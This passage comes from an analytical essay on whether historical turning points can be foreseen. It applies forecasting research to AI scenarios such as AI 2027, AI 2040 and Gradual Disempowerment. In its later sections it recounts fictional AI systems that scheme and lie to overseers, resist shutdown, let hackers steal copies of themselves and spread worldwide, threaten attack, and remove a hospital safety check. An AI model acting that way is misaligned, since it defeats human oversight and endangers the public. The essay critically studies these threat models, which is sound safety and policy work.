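| Who would hold the choice | Yes | Largely, a few ministers and monarchs | No |
| What they would choose | No | No | No |

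### Popper on new knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because it depends strongly on how knowledge grows. He held that nobody can predict that growth scientifically, since anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

Popper was attacking Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of historical development. He did not object to conditional predictions, such as that tariffs on food will raise the cost of living. He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance, but he argued that this is possible only because the solar system, unlike human societies, is repetitive and almost isolated from outside influences.

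The argument works well against anyone who claims to know the content of a future discovery, but less well against someone who predicts only that a discovery will come. In *The World Set Free* (1914), the novelist H. G. Wells described aircraft dropping atomic bombs in a war in the 1950s. Wells had read about radioactivity but had no idea how to build such a bomb, and his fictional bombs go on exploding for days. His forecast was still good enough to be useful, and its date was only about a decade too late.

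Popper's argument is more of a problem for forecasts of what people will choose. Whether a committee in 2027 has convincing evidence against its own AI system depends on methods for inspecting such systems, and researchers may not have invented the important ones when a scenario is written. A forecaster can foresee the dilemma without knowing what options the committee will have.

### Kuran on revolutions that surprise everyone

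In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. Under a repressive government, many people hide their real opinions, which Kuran called preference falsification. As in Granovetter's model of a crowd, each person has a threshold for joining a protest, but this threshold is private and falls as the person becomes angrier or less afraid.

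Suppose a town has ten people, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. At first, only the person with a threshold of 0 protests. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad day at a government office, and their threshold falls to 1. That person joins, and the two protesters bring in the other person with a threshold of 2. The three of them bring in the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine people are protesting. The last person stays at home because they would need ten others.

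Suppose a neighbouring town is identical except that one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a threshold of 3 instead. After the same bad day at the office, the protest stops at two people. Before that day, a visitor to either town would have seen one protester and nine apparently contented citizens. Measuring the general level of anger wouldn't have helped much either. Even if the six people in the first town with thresholds of 4 or more had all become angry enough to need only two companions, there would still have been only one protester.

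Kuran cited a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Asked whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, only 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true level of surprise may have been even higher because of hindsight bias. Even Lenin, a professional revolutionary, told an audience in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, less than two months before the tsar abdicated.

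The model is weak as an explanation because nobody can observe the thresholds. Any outcome can be made to fit afterwards, by inferring that the thresholds were close together if a revolution happened and that there was a gap if it didn't. But Kuran's citizens have opinions that an anonymous survey could partly uncover, unlike Ermakoff's undecided deputies. Good survey data might therefore show that a government is vulnerable, but not which month it will fall or which person's bad experience will trigger its fall.

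### What diplomats thought was important

Danto argued that even a perfect witness could not know which events later historians would care about. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) measured how well real witnesses do, using 1,952,029 cables sent to and from American diplomats between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, for the government's published record of its foreign policy.

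The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time by scoring 22 labels its author could attach, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether the president or secretary of state needed to see it. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, including the Iranian revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. The scores also separated the cables chosen for the published record quite reliably from an equal number of others. In the full collection, though, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones.

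Risi and colleagues then trained a computer program on the cables from 1973 to 1978, using their full text as well as their labels, and tested it on the 321,654 cables from 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of those.

| Method | Cables flagged as historic | Flags that were right | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Trained program | 200 | 27 | 141 |

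Cables the program flagged were about 250 times as likely as random ones to be among the historians' choices, but historians had still not chosen about six in seven of them. The program did very badly on a cable about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people, which looked like routine administration in 1979. Historians later chose it because they saw it as part of the history of gay rights.

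These figures make foresight look somewhat worse than it was. Of the program's 173 wrong flags, 83 were on cables about the same subjects as those it flagged correctly, and historians had little reason to print every cable on a subject. The secrecy labels are also a rough guide to what diplomats thought, because they show that a message was sensitive, not that its author considered it historic. On the other hand, the program learned what historians care about from choices they made decades later, which nobody could have done in 1979.

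Turning points are hard to recognise in advance largely because unimportant events far outnumber them, and AI forecasts would face the same problem. Suppose companies and governments hold 1,000 important meetings about AI over the next few years, and one of them is decisive. Even an excellent observer, who recognises the decisive meeting 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the others, would raise about 50 false alarms. Any particular alarm would therefore have less than a 2 per cent chance of being right.

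### Recessions

Economists who forecast recessions have advantages over forecasters of political crises, including frequent data, an agreed definition and many past cases. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared average private forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened 153 times.

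In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast predicted one in only five of the 153 cases. By April of the recession year, forecasters were still missing 69. By October, they correctly predicted 118, but they also predicted 33 recessions that didn't happen. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were about as poor.

Counting recessions this way is a little harsh, because a forecaster who sees a 40 per cent chance of a recession will usually still predict positive growth, the more likely result. But early forecasts showed little sign of even this much worry. In the spring before a recession year, they were close to the forecasts for any other year, and they began to differ only around the middle of that year. From then on, forecasters revised their figures in the right direction but too slowly. An and colleagues found that forecasters also underestimated booms, so the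 problem was not simply optimism.

Some foreseen recessions may also be missing from the record because somebody prevented them. If a central bank sees a recession coming and cuts interest rates in time to prevent it, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm. An AI scenario that persuades people to act could look wrong for the same reason.

### Political instability

The best evidence that people can foresee upheavals comes from Jack Goldstone, who also argued that the Industrial Revolution depended on the wind in 1688. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) studied civil wars, collapses of democracy or state authority, and mass killings by governments. They compared each of 117 outbreaks between 1955 and 2003 with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time.

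The model used four facts about each country to classify correctly, two years in advance, more than 80 per cent of both the countries that became unstable and those that stayed stable. The facts were the country's type of government, its infant mortality rate, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority. Partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions were by far the most at risk, with odds of instability more than thirty times those of full autocracies. The model used no information about plots, speeches or the personalities of leaders.

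The model predicted which countries were in danger much better than it predicted when trouble would come. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth would have an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. That is roughly a one-in-eight chance in any given year, so anyone who named a particular year would usually be wrong, even about the most fragile countries.

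The figure of 80 per cent also comes from a sample in which a quarter of the cases were outbreaks, whereas outbreaks began in only about 1.9 per cent of all the country-years that Goldstone and colleagues recorded. At that rate, 1,000 country-years would contain 19 outbreaks. If its error rates stayed the same, the model would catch about 15 of them and raise some 177 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve would be right. The model would still help a government decide where to send diplomats, because the government would otherwise have to watch every country equally closely.

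Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's accuracy peaked between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it on new data, and then declined. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, account for only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. A forecast based on structural conditions works only while those conditions keep affecting stability in the same way, which is a serious problem for anyone forecasting a period in which AI may change how governments and armies operate.

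### Language models that have not read the future

The basic problem with tests on past events is that the people setting and answering the questions know what happened. Ordinary language models have the same problem because their training text describes the outcomes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and found that telling them to ignore everything after a certain date did not solve it. The models still used information from after that date, even when their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction.

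Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used books, parliamentary debates and other English texts from 1700 to 1913. They gave the model short descriptions of 2,344 events, dated between 1700 and 2025, and measured its "surprise", meaning how improbable each description was according to the model. A phrase that the model gives a one-in-two chance counts as one bit of surprise, and each halving of the chance adds another bit. Dividing the total by the length of the text makes long and short descriptions comparable. The model's surprise was higher for events after 1913 than for earlier ones, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly level throughout.

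In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did much the same with nearly 5,000 events and a larger model trained on text from before 1931. Surprise rose after 1930, most noticeably for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This kind of measure cannot yet show whether anyone could have foreseen a turning point. Both new words and new events add to the measured surprise, so a model trained on text up to 1913 would give a low probability to a sentence about radar even if it rated a European war as almost certain. A better test would be to ask the model for the probability of a great war by 1920, and compare its answers to many such questions with what happened.

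The old text also has to be free of later information. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the pre-1931 model's answers treat a second world war as unlikely. Many people in 1930 would have agreed, but Levine and colleagues admit that later text slipped into the training data and that the model can give some details of that war. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticises Levine and colleagues for not publishing enough evidence for others to reproduce their work on forecasting. Even without later text, models like these are not yet a good substitute for people of the time. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They found none that was fully convincing, though they saw progress.

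In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models on text up to each year from 1999 to 2024 and had them complete sentences about later events. The models got none of 76 right. They also failed to name a single later president, although the dates of American elections are fixed. These results aren't strong evidence against foresight, because the models were small and had to give one answer instead of a probability. The 1999 model named Bill Clinton as the winner of the 2000 election, even though the constitution barred him from a third term. The researchers were checking that no later information had leaked into the training text, so for them a wrong answer was a good result.

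*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by scoring forecasts of whether something will happen separately from forecasts of when. It uses five real events, including an American tariff dispute and a conflict between the United States and Iran, with all the names replaced and the dates shifted. Six modern models read each story up to a certain point and forecast the next three months. On both scales, 100 is perfect and simple guessing scores about 50.

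GPT-5.5 did best, scoring about 75 both on whether events would happen and on when. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 74 on whether and 67 on when, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63 and 70, so skill at one kind of forecast evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the other. The models also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever dominated the news would continue, which makes turning points harder to spot. More recent models may do better. The test covered only five stories over three months, which is too little to say much about rare events.

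### Gilman's several futures

If people can often see that a window for change is likely, but not when it will open or what change will follow, they could prepare for several futures instead of trying to predict one. The historian Nils Gilman proposes this in *Thinking Historically about the Future* (2026).

Gilman starts from the way historians explain the past by weighing structure, the agency of people and organisations, and contingency, or chance. For example, the COVID-19 pandemic began by chance in late 2019, as Donald Trump was seeking re-election and just after scientists had spent decades developing a new kind of vaccine technology. To explain what followed, historians have to consider the technology, the politicians' decisions and the accident of timing. Gilman thinks social scientists have argued at length about structure and agency but have usually treated contingency as leftover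 noise.

We can't tell in advance which parts of the present will matter. Gilman's example is influencer culture, which might shape the next fifty years or might be a passing fashion. He therefore recommends "structured anticipation", which begins with a careful assessment of the structural forces now at work, including how uncertain we are about them. It then uses written scenarios to show how different choices and accidents could interact with those forces.

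Someone might ask whether AI research will speed up sharply, whether the leading governments will cooperate, and whether a serious AI accident will come early. Answering each question yes or no gives eight possible futures, and a government can then look for measures that help in most of them. Better ways to test AI systems for hidden goals would help in nearly all eight, while a detailed plan for one company's vote in October would help in very few.

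Gilman's cautionary example is modernisation theory, which he wrote about in an earlier book. In the 1950s and 1960s, many American social scientists identified the forces that they thought had made Western countries rich and democratic, and expected those forces to do the same for every other country. Gilman shows some of the same confidence when he describes today's deep forces, including climate change and the relative decline of the United States, as "inexorable". A scenario writer who agrees will leave out any future in which one of these forces reverses.

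The method also can't cover every possible future. Ten questions with two answers each would produce 1,024 futures, so the writer has to choose a few, and that choice depends on the same judgement that makes single predictions unreliable. Gilman accepts a related point from the writer Stewart Brand, that a scenario has to seem plausible now to be useful, but the real future need not seem plausible now. He answers that the aim is to widen people's sense of what could happen and to have a plan ready, not to predict. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't support a writer's claim to know which moment will be decisive.

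### Choices with a date

Some important decisions are scheduled years in advance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Diplomats in 1970 therefore knew roughly when the choice would come and who would make it. They could not have known that by then the Soviet Union would no longer exist, or that South Africa would have built nuclear weapons and given them up. In May 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

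A scheduled vote can also lead to changes that almost nobody expects. In April 1989, Poland's communist government and the opposition movement Solidarity agreed to hold partly free elections in June, so everyone knew the date two months in advance. Solidarity won all but one of the 100 seats in the Senate and every seat it could contest in the lower house, a result that astonished both sides. By September, Poland had a government led by a non-communist. Kuran's model helps explain the surprise, because a secret ballot let people reveal opinions they had been hiding.

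Deadlines are less reliable when the people they bind can move them. Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the European Union, which set a deadline of 29 March 2019. After several extensions, it left on 31 January 2020.

People can know when a choice will be made without knowing how much will depend on it. The United States has held sixty presidential elections, and historians would call only a few of them turning points. Many of the most consequential choices were not scheduled, including those that made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 and those made during the Cuban missile crisis.

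A rule can settle in advance who will make a decision, even if nobody knows when it will be needed. President Kennedy's death on 22 November 1963 was unexpected, but it was already settled that Lyndon Johnson would succeed him. In *AI 2027*, the White House creates the Oversight Committee only after the leak, so nobody could have named its members a year earlier. A government could instead decide now which findings about an AI system would require a vote, who would vote and how soon. It still wouldn't know when those findings would appear, but the people chosen to vote would have time to study the question before they had to decide.

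## What the tests show about published AI scenarios

The vote in *AI 2027* has not happened, so there are no records of it to check. Readers can still ask how the scenario's writers arrived at the vote, whether each event in the story follows from the one before, and how much of the ending would stay the same if the assumptions changed.

### How the vote became a turning point

Kokotajlo and colleagues started at the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, without aiming for a particular one. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times, until they had a story they found plausible, which became the race ending. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

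The race ending was written forwards, which gives some protection against hindsight bias, because its writers did not know at first how the story would end. By the second draft they did, and with each rewrite they could adjust earlier events to fit the ending.

The slowdown ending has less protection, because its writers chose the outcome first. They explain in an appendix that they started from the committee's decision and looked for the course of events most likely to keep humans in control. The vote became the turning point only when they attached a second ending there. They could have attached it elsewhere, such as at two later points in the race ending: in November 2027, when the President turns down China's offer of a pause, or a month later, when people could probably still switch Agent-5 off if they tried. The vote may still be the best place for a fork, but the writers' choice to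 put one there is not evidence that it is.

Asking what would happen next also introduces a bias. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a largely admiring review by one member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Wars, tariffs and scandals are each unlikely in any given month, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step leaves them out, and most of them would slow AI development. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each usually takes one month but has a one-in-four chance of taking five. A writer who picks the most likely length for every stage will show the project taking ten months, but the average is twenty. Kokotajlo and colleagues knew about this problem. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI, but that a later date was more likely than not.

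The writers are also frank about their uncertainty. In one appendix, they explain that they had to guess at the strategy of systems smarter than themselves, but kept the later part of the story concrete because simply asserting that the AI would find some way to win would have removed much of the project's value. In another, they concede that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, luck, and "virtuous people winning power struggles". These statements are a good answer to the charge that they claim to know the future, but may not help readers much, since readers are likely to remember the story better than the appendices.

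### Marcus on narrative technique

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the scenario persuades through storytelling rather than forecasting. One of his best examples is its shift from technology to politics. Just when a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the story turns to the President's advisers, who have seen the system in a briefing and agree that human-level AI is near. Their reaction makes the system seem real without explaining how anyone built it. Marcus also complains that Kokotajlo and colleagues give no probabilities for other futures.

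He then tries to show how unlikely the race ending is. He supposes it depends on eight independent steps and gives each a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent chance given to each step. If each step has an even chance, the total is one in 256, and if each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about one in six. The steps are also not independent, because an AI that is excellent at AI research makes most of the later technical steps more likely. Some failures would only delay the story, as Marcus notes, and other routes could lead to the same disaster. His calculation is a fair warning against believing every detail of the story, but it is not a reasonable estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI.

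Marcus also expected AI agents to remain error-prone demonstrations for years, but coding agents spread rapidly in early 2026, as *AI 2027* had forecast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, counts this among its successes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

But success in predicting coding agents is little evidence that the scenario is right about the committee. The web edition of *AI 2027* comes with forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, but none of how officials would vote. For the politics, the writers drew on tabletop exercises, in which people play the leaders of companies and governments. These games can turn up moves that one writer would not have thought of, but the players know they are in a game about an AI crisis, while real officials would have many other things on their minds. Marcus's criticism is therefore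 strongest when applied to the committee's vote, on which the scenario hinges.

### Scoring the five claims

| Claim | How well *AI 2027* supports it |
|---|---|
| A short window will occur in which the outcome is still open | Plausible, if researchers catch the AI in time |
| One small body will hold the choice | Weak, unless its company has a long lead |
| The choice will change the outcome | Plausible, but by much less than the two endings suggest |
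| The effect will last | Strong for extinction, mixed for the slowdown |
| A writer can identify the moment beforehand | Weak for the date, better for the kind of choice |

Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no memo, leak or committee vote. If researchers did catch it, Ermakoff's work on frightened assemblies is good reason to think the committee could vote either way.

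The committee also has less control than it seems to, because its slowdown works only because people outside it make the right choices too. After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks. To protect that lead, the President effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders could have fought the shutdown in court, but they agree to it in return for a place in the merged project. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power later puts OpenBrain ahead again.

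Several other things have to go well in the slowdown ending. The enlarged research team has to prove that Agent-4 is lying, and then find a training method that gives its successor the right goals, which takes about three months. The committee's members have to refrain from seizing power. China has to accept a treaty instead of going to war. Counting the merger, that is five steps. If each has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, a vote to slow down has about a 33 per cent chance of ending well. If a vote to continue had a 10 per cent chance, the probability jump would be about 23 percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative, but with a jump of that size the vote would be extremely important and still not settle the future. MIRI's reviewer, who finds only the race ending realistic, would presumably put the jump lower.

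Extinction is permanent, so the race ending easily passes the test of a lasting effect. The slowdown ending is less settled, because the Oversight Committee could hand its control of the AI systems back to democratic institutions or keep power indefinitely. In an appendix on who rules the future, Kokotajlo and colleagues call both outcomes plausible and expect a struggle over this in 2028. So the October 2027 vote would decide whether people survived to have that struggle, but not whether they ended up in a democracy.

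Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly foresaw that companies would have to choose between safety and speed. Real companies have already faced milder versions of the committee's choice. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI disclosed that in September 2026 it had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model to do safety work, though this set it back against competitors. But when a choice keeps recurring, the outcome is less likely to depend on any one occasion.

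### How rivals shrink a decision

Suppose that one laboratory will certainly take some risky step unless its committee refuses. Each of its rivals has a 50 per cent chance of taking the same step, whatever the others do. If the laboratory goes ahead, the chance that somebody takes the step is 1. If it refuses and has n rivals, the chance is

1 − 0.5ⁿ

The refusal lowers the chance from 1 to 0.75 with two rivals, but only to 0.97 with five. The 50 per cent figure is illustrative, but for any figure not close to zero, the effect of one refusal shrinks quickly as rivals are added.

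Rivals may also respond to the refusal, either by refusing too or by hurrying. The table shows what happens if the refusal lowers each rival's chance from 50 per cent to 30, leaves it unchanged, or raises it to 70.

| Number of rivals | Chance that someone takes the step if rivals follow the example | If rivals ignore it | If rivals hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
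| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | Over 0.99 |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that rivals often follow, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness, and adopting a safety practice is a smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a more powerful model. OpenAI paused in September, before Anthropic announced its own delay in November, so the two companies may also have been responding to the same worries instead of copying each other. Either way, their choices were probably not independent.

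*AI 2027* includes few serious rivals to OpenBrain, and the other companies start the story three to nine months behind it. MIRI's reviewer considers this one of the scenario's main mistakes, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties, publish results and sometimes spy, all of which helps the companies behind to keep up. Amodei's description of the industry supports the reviewer. He writes, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

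The calculation is limited because it counts only whether somebody takes the step, not when or how carefully. A cautious company that takes the step first may do less harm than a careless one. A committee with five rivals may still do a lot of good if it uses its lead to find a safer method and gives that method away.

### The same story with closer competitors

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the January 2026 scenario in which two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind OpenBrain, describes how such a race might go. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The public and the government are therefore already alarmed when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris Labs' model, Elara-3, to test each other, and then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

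The shutdown order comes too late because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. From China, it sends more copies to computers around the world and later publishes itself online. More than a dozen governments start using it. In December the misaligned systems threaten to attack, then offer to leave Earth to humanity in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe. People survive and prosper, but the decision to shut down the dangerous system does not determine the outcome.

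OpenBrain's closer rivals may not explain all of this, because the scenario also has Agent-4 resist. In *AI 2027*, the same system accepts its shutdown, which Kokotajlo, in a comment on the newer scenario, admits is a flaw. Separating the two effects would require two more scenarios, one with close rivals and an AI that gives in, and one with a clear leader and an AI that resists.

Rivals also help in this version. Elaris has a trustworthy system ready when Agent-4 fails, and the hospital deaths, caused by companies rushing their products to market, persuade the government to act sooner. If three companies each had an independent 30 per cent chance of aligning their best system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66 per cent. This is an advantage of competition, provided the aligned system can hold off the others. The scenario's author admits to being more optimistic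 about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, which is partly why Elaris succeeds.

The author was surprised that such a different course of events led to an ending so similar to the slowdown in *AI 2027*. The two scenarios were not written independently, which weakens the resemblance as evidence that the outcome behaves like the marble in the bowl, ending up at the bottom wherever it starts. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events of the new scenario, and its author borrowed the idea of a jointly designed AI that enforces the final treaty. The author tried other endings but ran into problems with them, and concedes that the resemblance may come from a lack of imagination.

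### What a six-week delay achieved

On 30 November 2026, Amodei gave forecasters a real decision to analyse. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is very substantial when the companies are so close together.

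The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a six-week delay in pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland attributes the small effect mainly to Anthropic's other research continuing in the meantime, rather than to rivals, so a company can stop one activity without slowing down much overall.

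Two estimates suggest that a short wait repeated for each new model can delay AI progress more than a dramatic pause. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If the company kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the same rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check.

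The decision can be judged by its effect on safety as well as by the days of delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment work, and Yicai reports that it moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. If they find one serious flaw before training begins, the six weeks will have been worth far more than a three-day delay. But the estimate is evidence against the assumption that a company can hold back the whole field by postponing its next model.

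### AI 2040 as a plan

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its message is that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment, before superintelligence follows in 2040.

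Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it would be unfair to mark it down because governments are unlikely to follow it. In Alexander's account, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country behaves as it naturally would.

Some of the tests still apply, including Tetlock and Belkin's question of whether the imagined change is compatible with everything the writers leave unchanged. A reader of the plan's announcement raised a problem of this kind. American leaders who had come to see superintelligence as a grave danger, in a country where AI companies were unpopular, might well take over the companies, which the plan leaves in private hands. The same leaders might also reject the deal and try to win the race. The writers need to explain why their wise government would choose the plan's policy instead.

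Another test is whether the effect would last long enough. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties START and New START together held for decades before tensions over Ukraine undermined them, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If a treaty signed in 2028 had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 54 per cent chance of surviving until 2040. At 2 per cent a year, the chance would be about 78 per cent. This risk is one reason the plan's writers don't want the slowdown to last fifty years. They also estimate that a country training AI in secret on the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the true figure were four years, the treaty could fail even if nobody noticed any cheating.

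A plan also needs a fallback. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race anyway, Lifland says American companies should resume, but go as slowly as they can without losing. With this fallback, the proposal depends much less on one meeting between two leaders.

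The chance that anyone will adopt the plan does matter to someone deciding whether to work on it. If adoption would raise humanity's chance of a good future by 40 percentage points but has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the expected gain is about four points, before subtracting the plan's downsides. That would still be an enormous benefit from the work of a small organisation. But the same effort might do more good on less ambitious measures that are more likely to happen. The 40-point figure is also as hard to establish as the effect of the committee's vote.

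*AI 2040* is closer to the research on critical junctures than to a story that hinges on one decision. The two governments act decisively during a crisis, but the agreement works only because inspectors, companies and later leaders keep to it for more than ten years.

### Losing control without a vote

In other accounts, such as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people never make a decisive choice about AI. As AI systems overtake human experts in one field after another, companies use them to replace workers and then managers. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. Governments rely on AI to run the state, and citizens have less and less say. People lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it, and in the end they cannot get it back.

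This account does not depend on a narrow window, a powerful committee or a predicted date, which are three of the most doubtful claims in *AI 2027*. But it still has to explain why thousands of separate choices would all push in the same direction, and why people could not reverse them. It is also harder to test than *AI 2027*, which gives months for its events, so critics can say when it is wrong. A gradual decline is less specific and could fit almost any decade in which people use more AI.

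Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out conflict and collective agency. In them, a society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. The only feedback in either account makes the danger worse. In practice, people who see their jobs and influence disappearing may strike, protest, sue or vote for someone who promises to stop it.

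Suppose AI systems take over five percentage points of society's important decisions each year. After ten years, they will make half of them. If opposition wins back two points a year, reaching half will take almost seventeen years, and if it wins back five, AI systems will never reach half. A scenario that leaves out opposition can therefore get the outcome wrong as well as the date.

Resistance to a technology has sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactors. When the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and factories kept mechanising. Jedlička's examples and arguments show that conflict is likely, but not that the people resisting AI would win or that a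 violent struggle would leave society safer.

Kulveit and colleagues also reply, with good reason, that strikes work because employers need workers, and that governments listen partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in all these roles, people lose their means of resisting just as they gain more reason to resist. The outcome then depends on whether serious opposition comes while people still have that leverage, and so on how fast the change happens. An early protest or election has a better chance of making a difference than a later one.

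Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden break before the technology itself does, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank when its customers rush to withdraw their money. This would bring turning points back into the gradual account. But they would come from the reactions of millions of people, and a scenario writer would find it as hard to predict when they would happen as observers did with the revolutions of 1989.

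One way to test the gradual account is to see what happens when people try to take work back from AI. A hospital that withdraws a faulty AI system has kept its ability to choose if its doctors carry on without it. If they have forgotten how to do the work, or the hospital no longer employs enough of them, it has lost some of that ability, even if nobody there decided to give it up.
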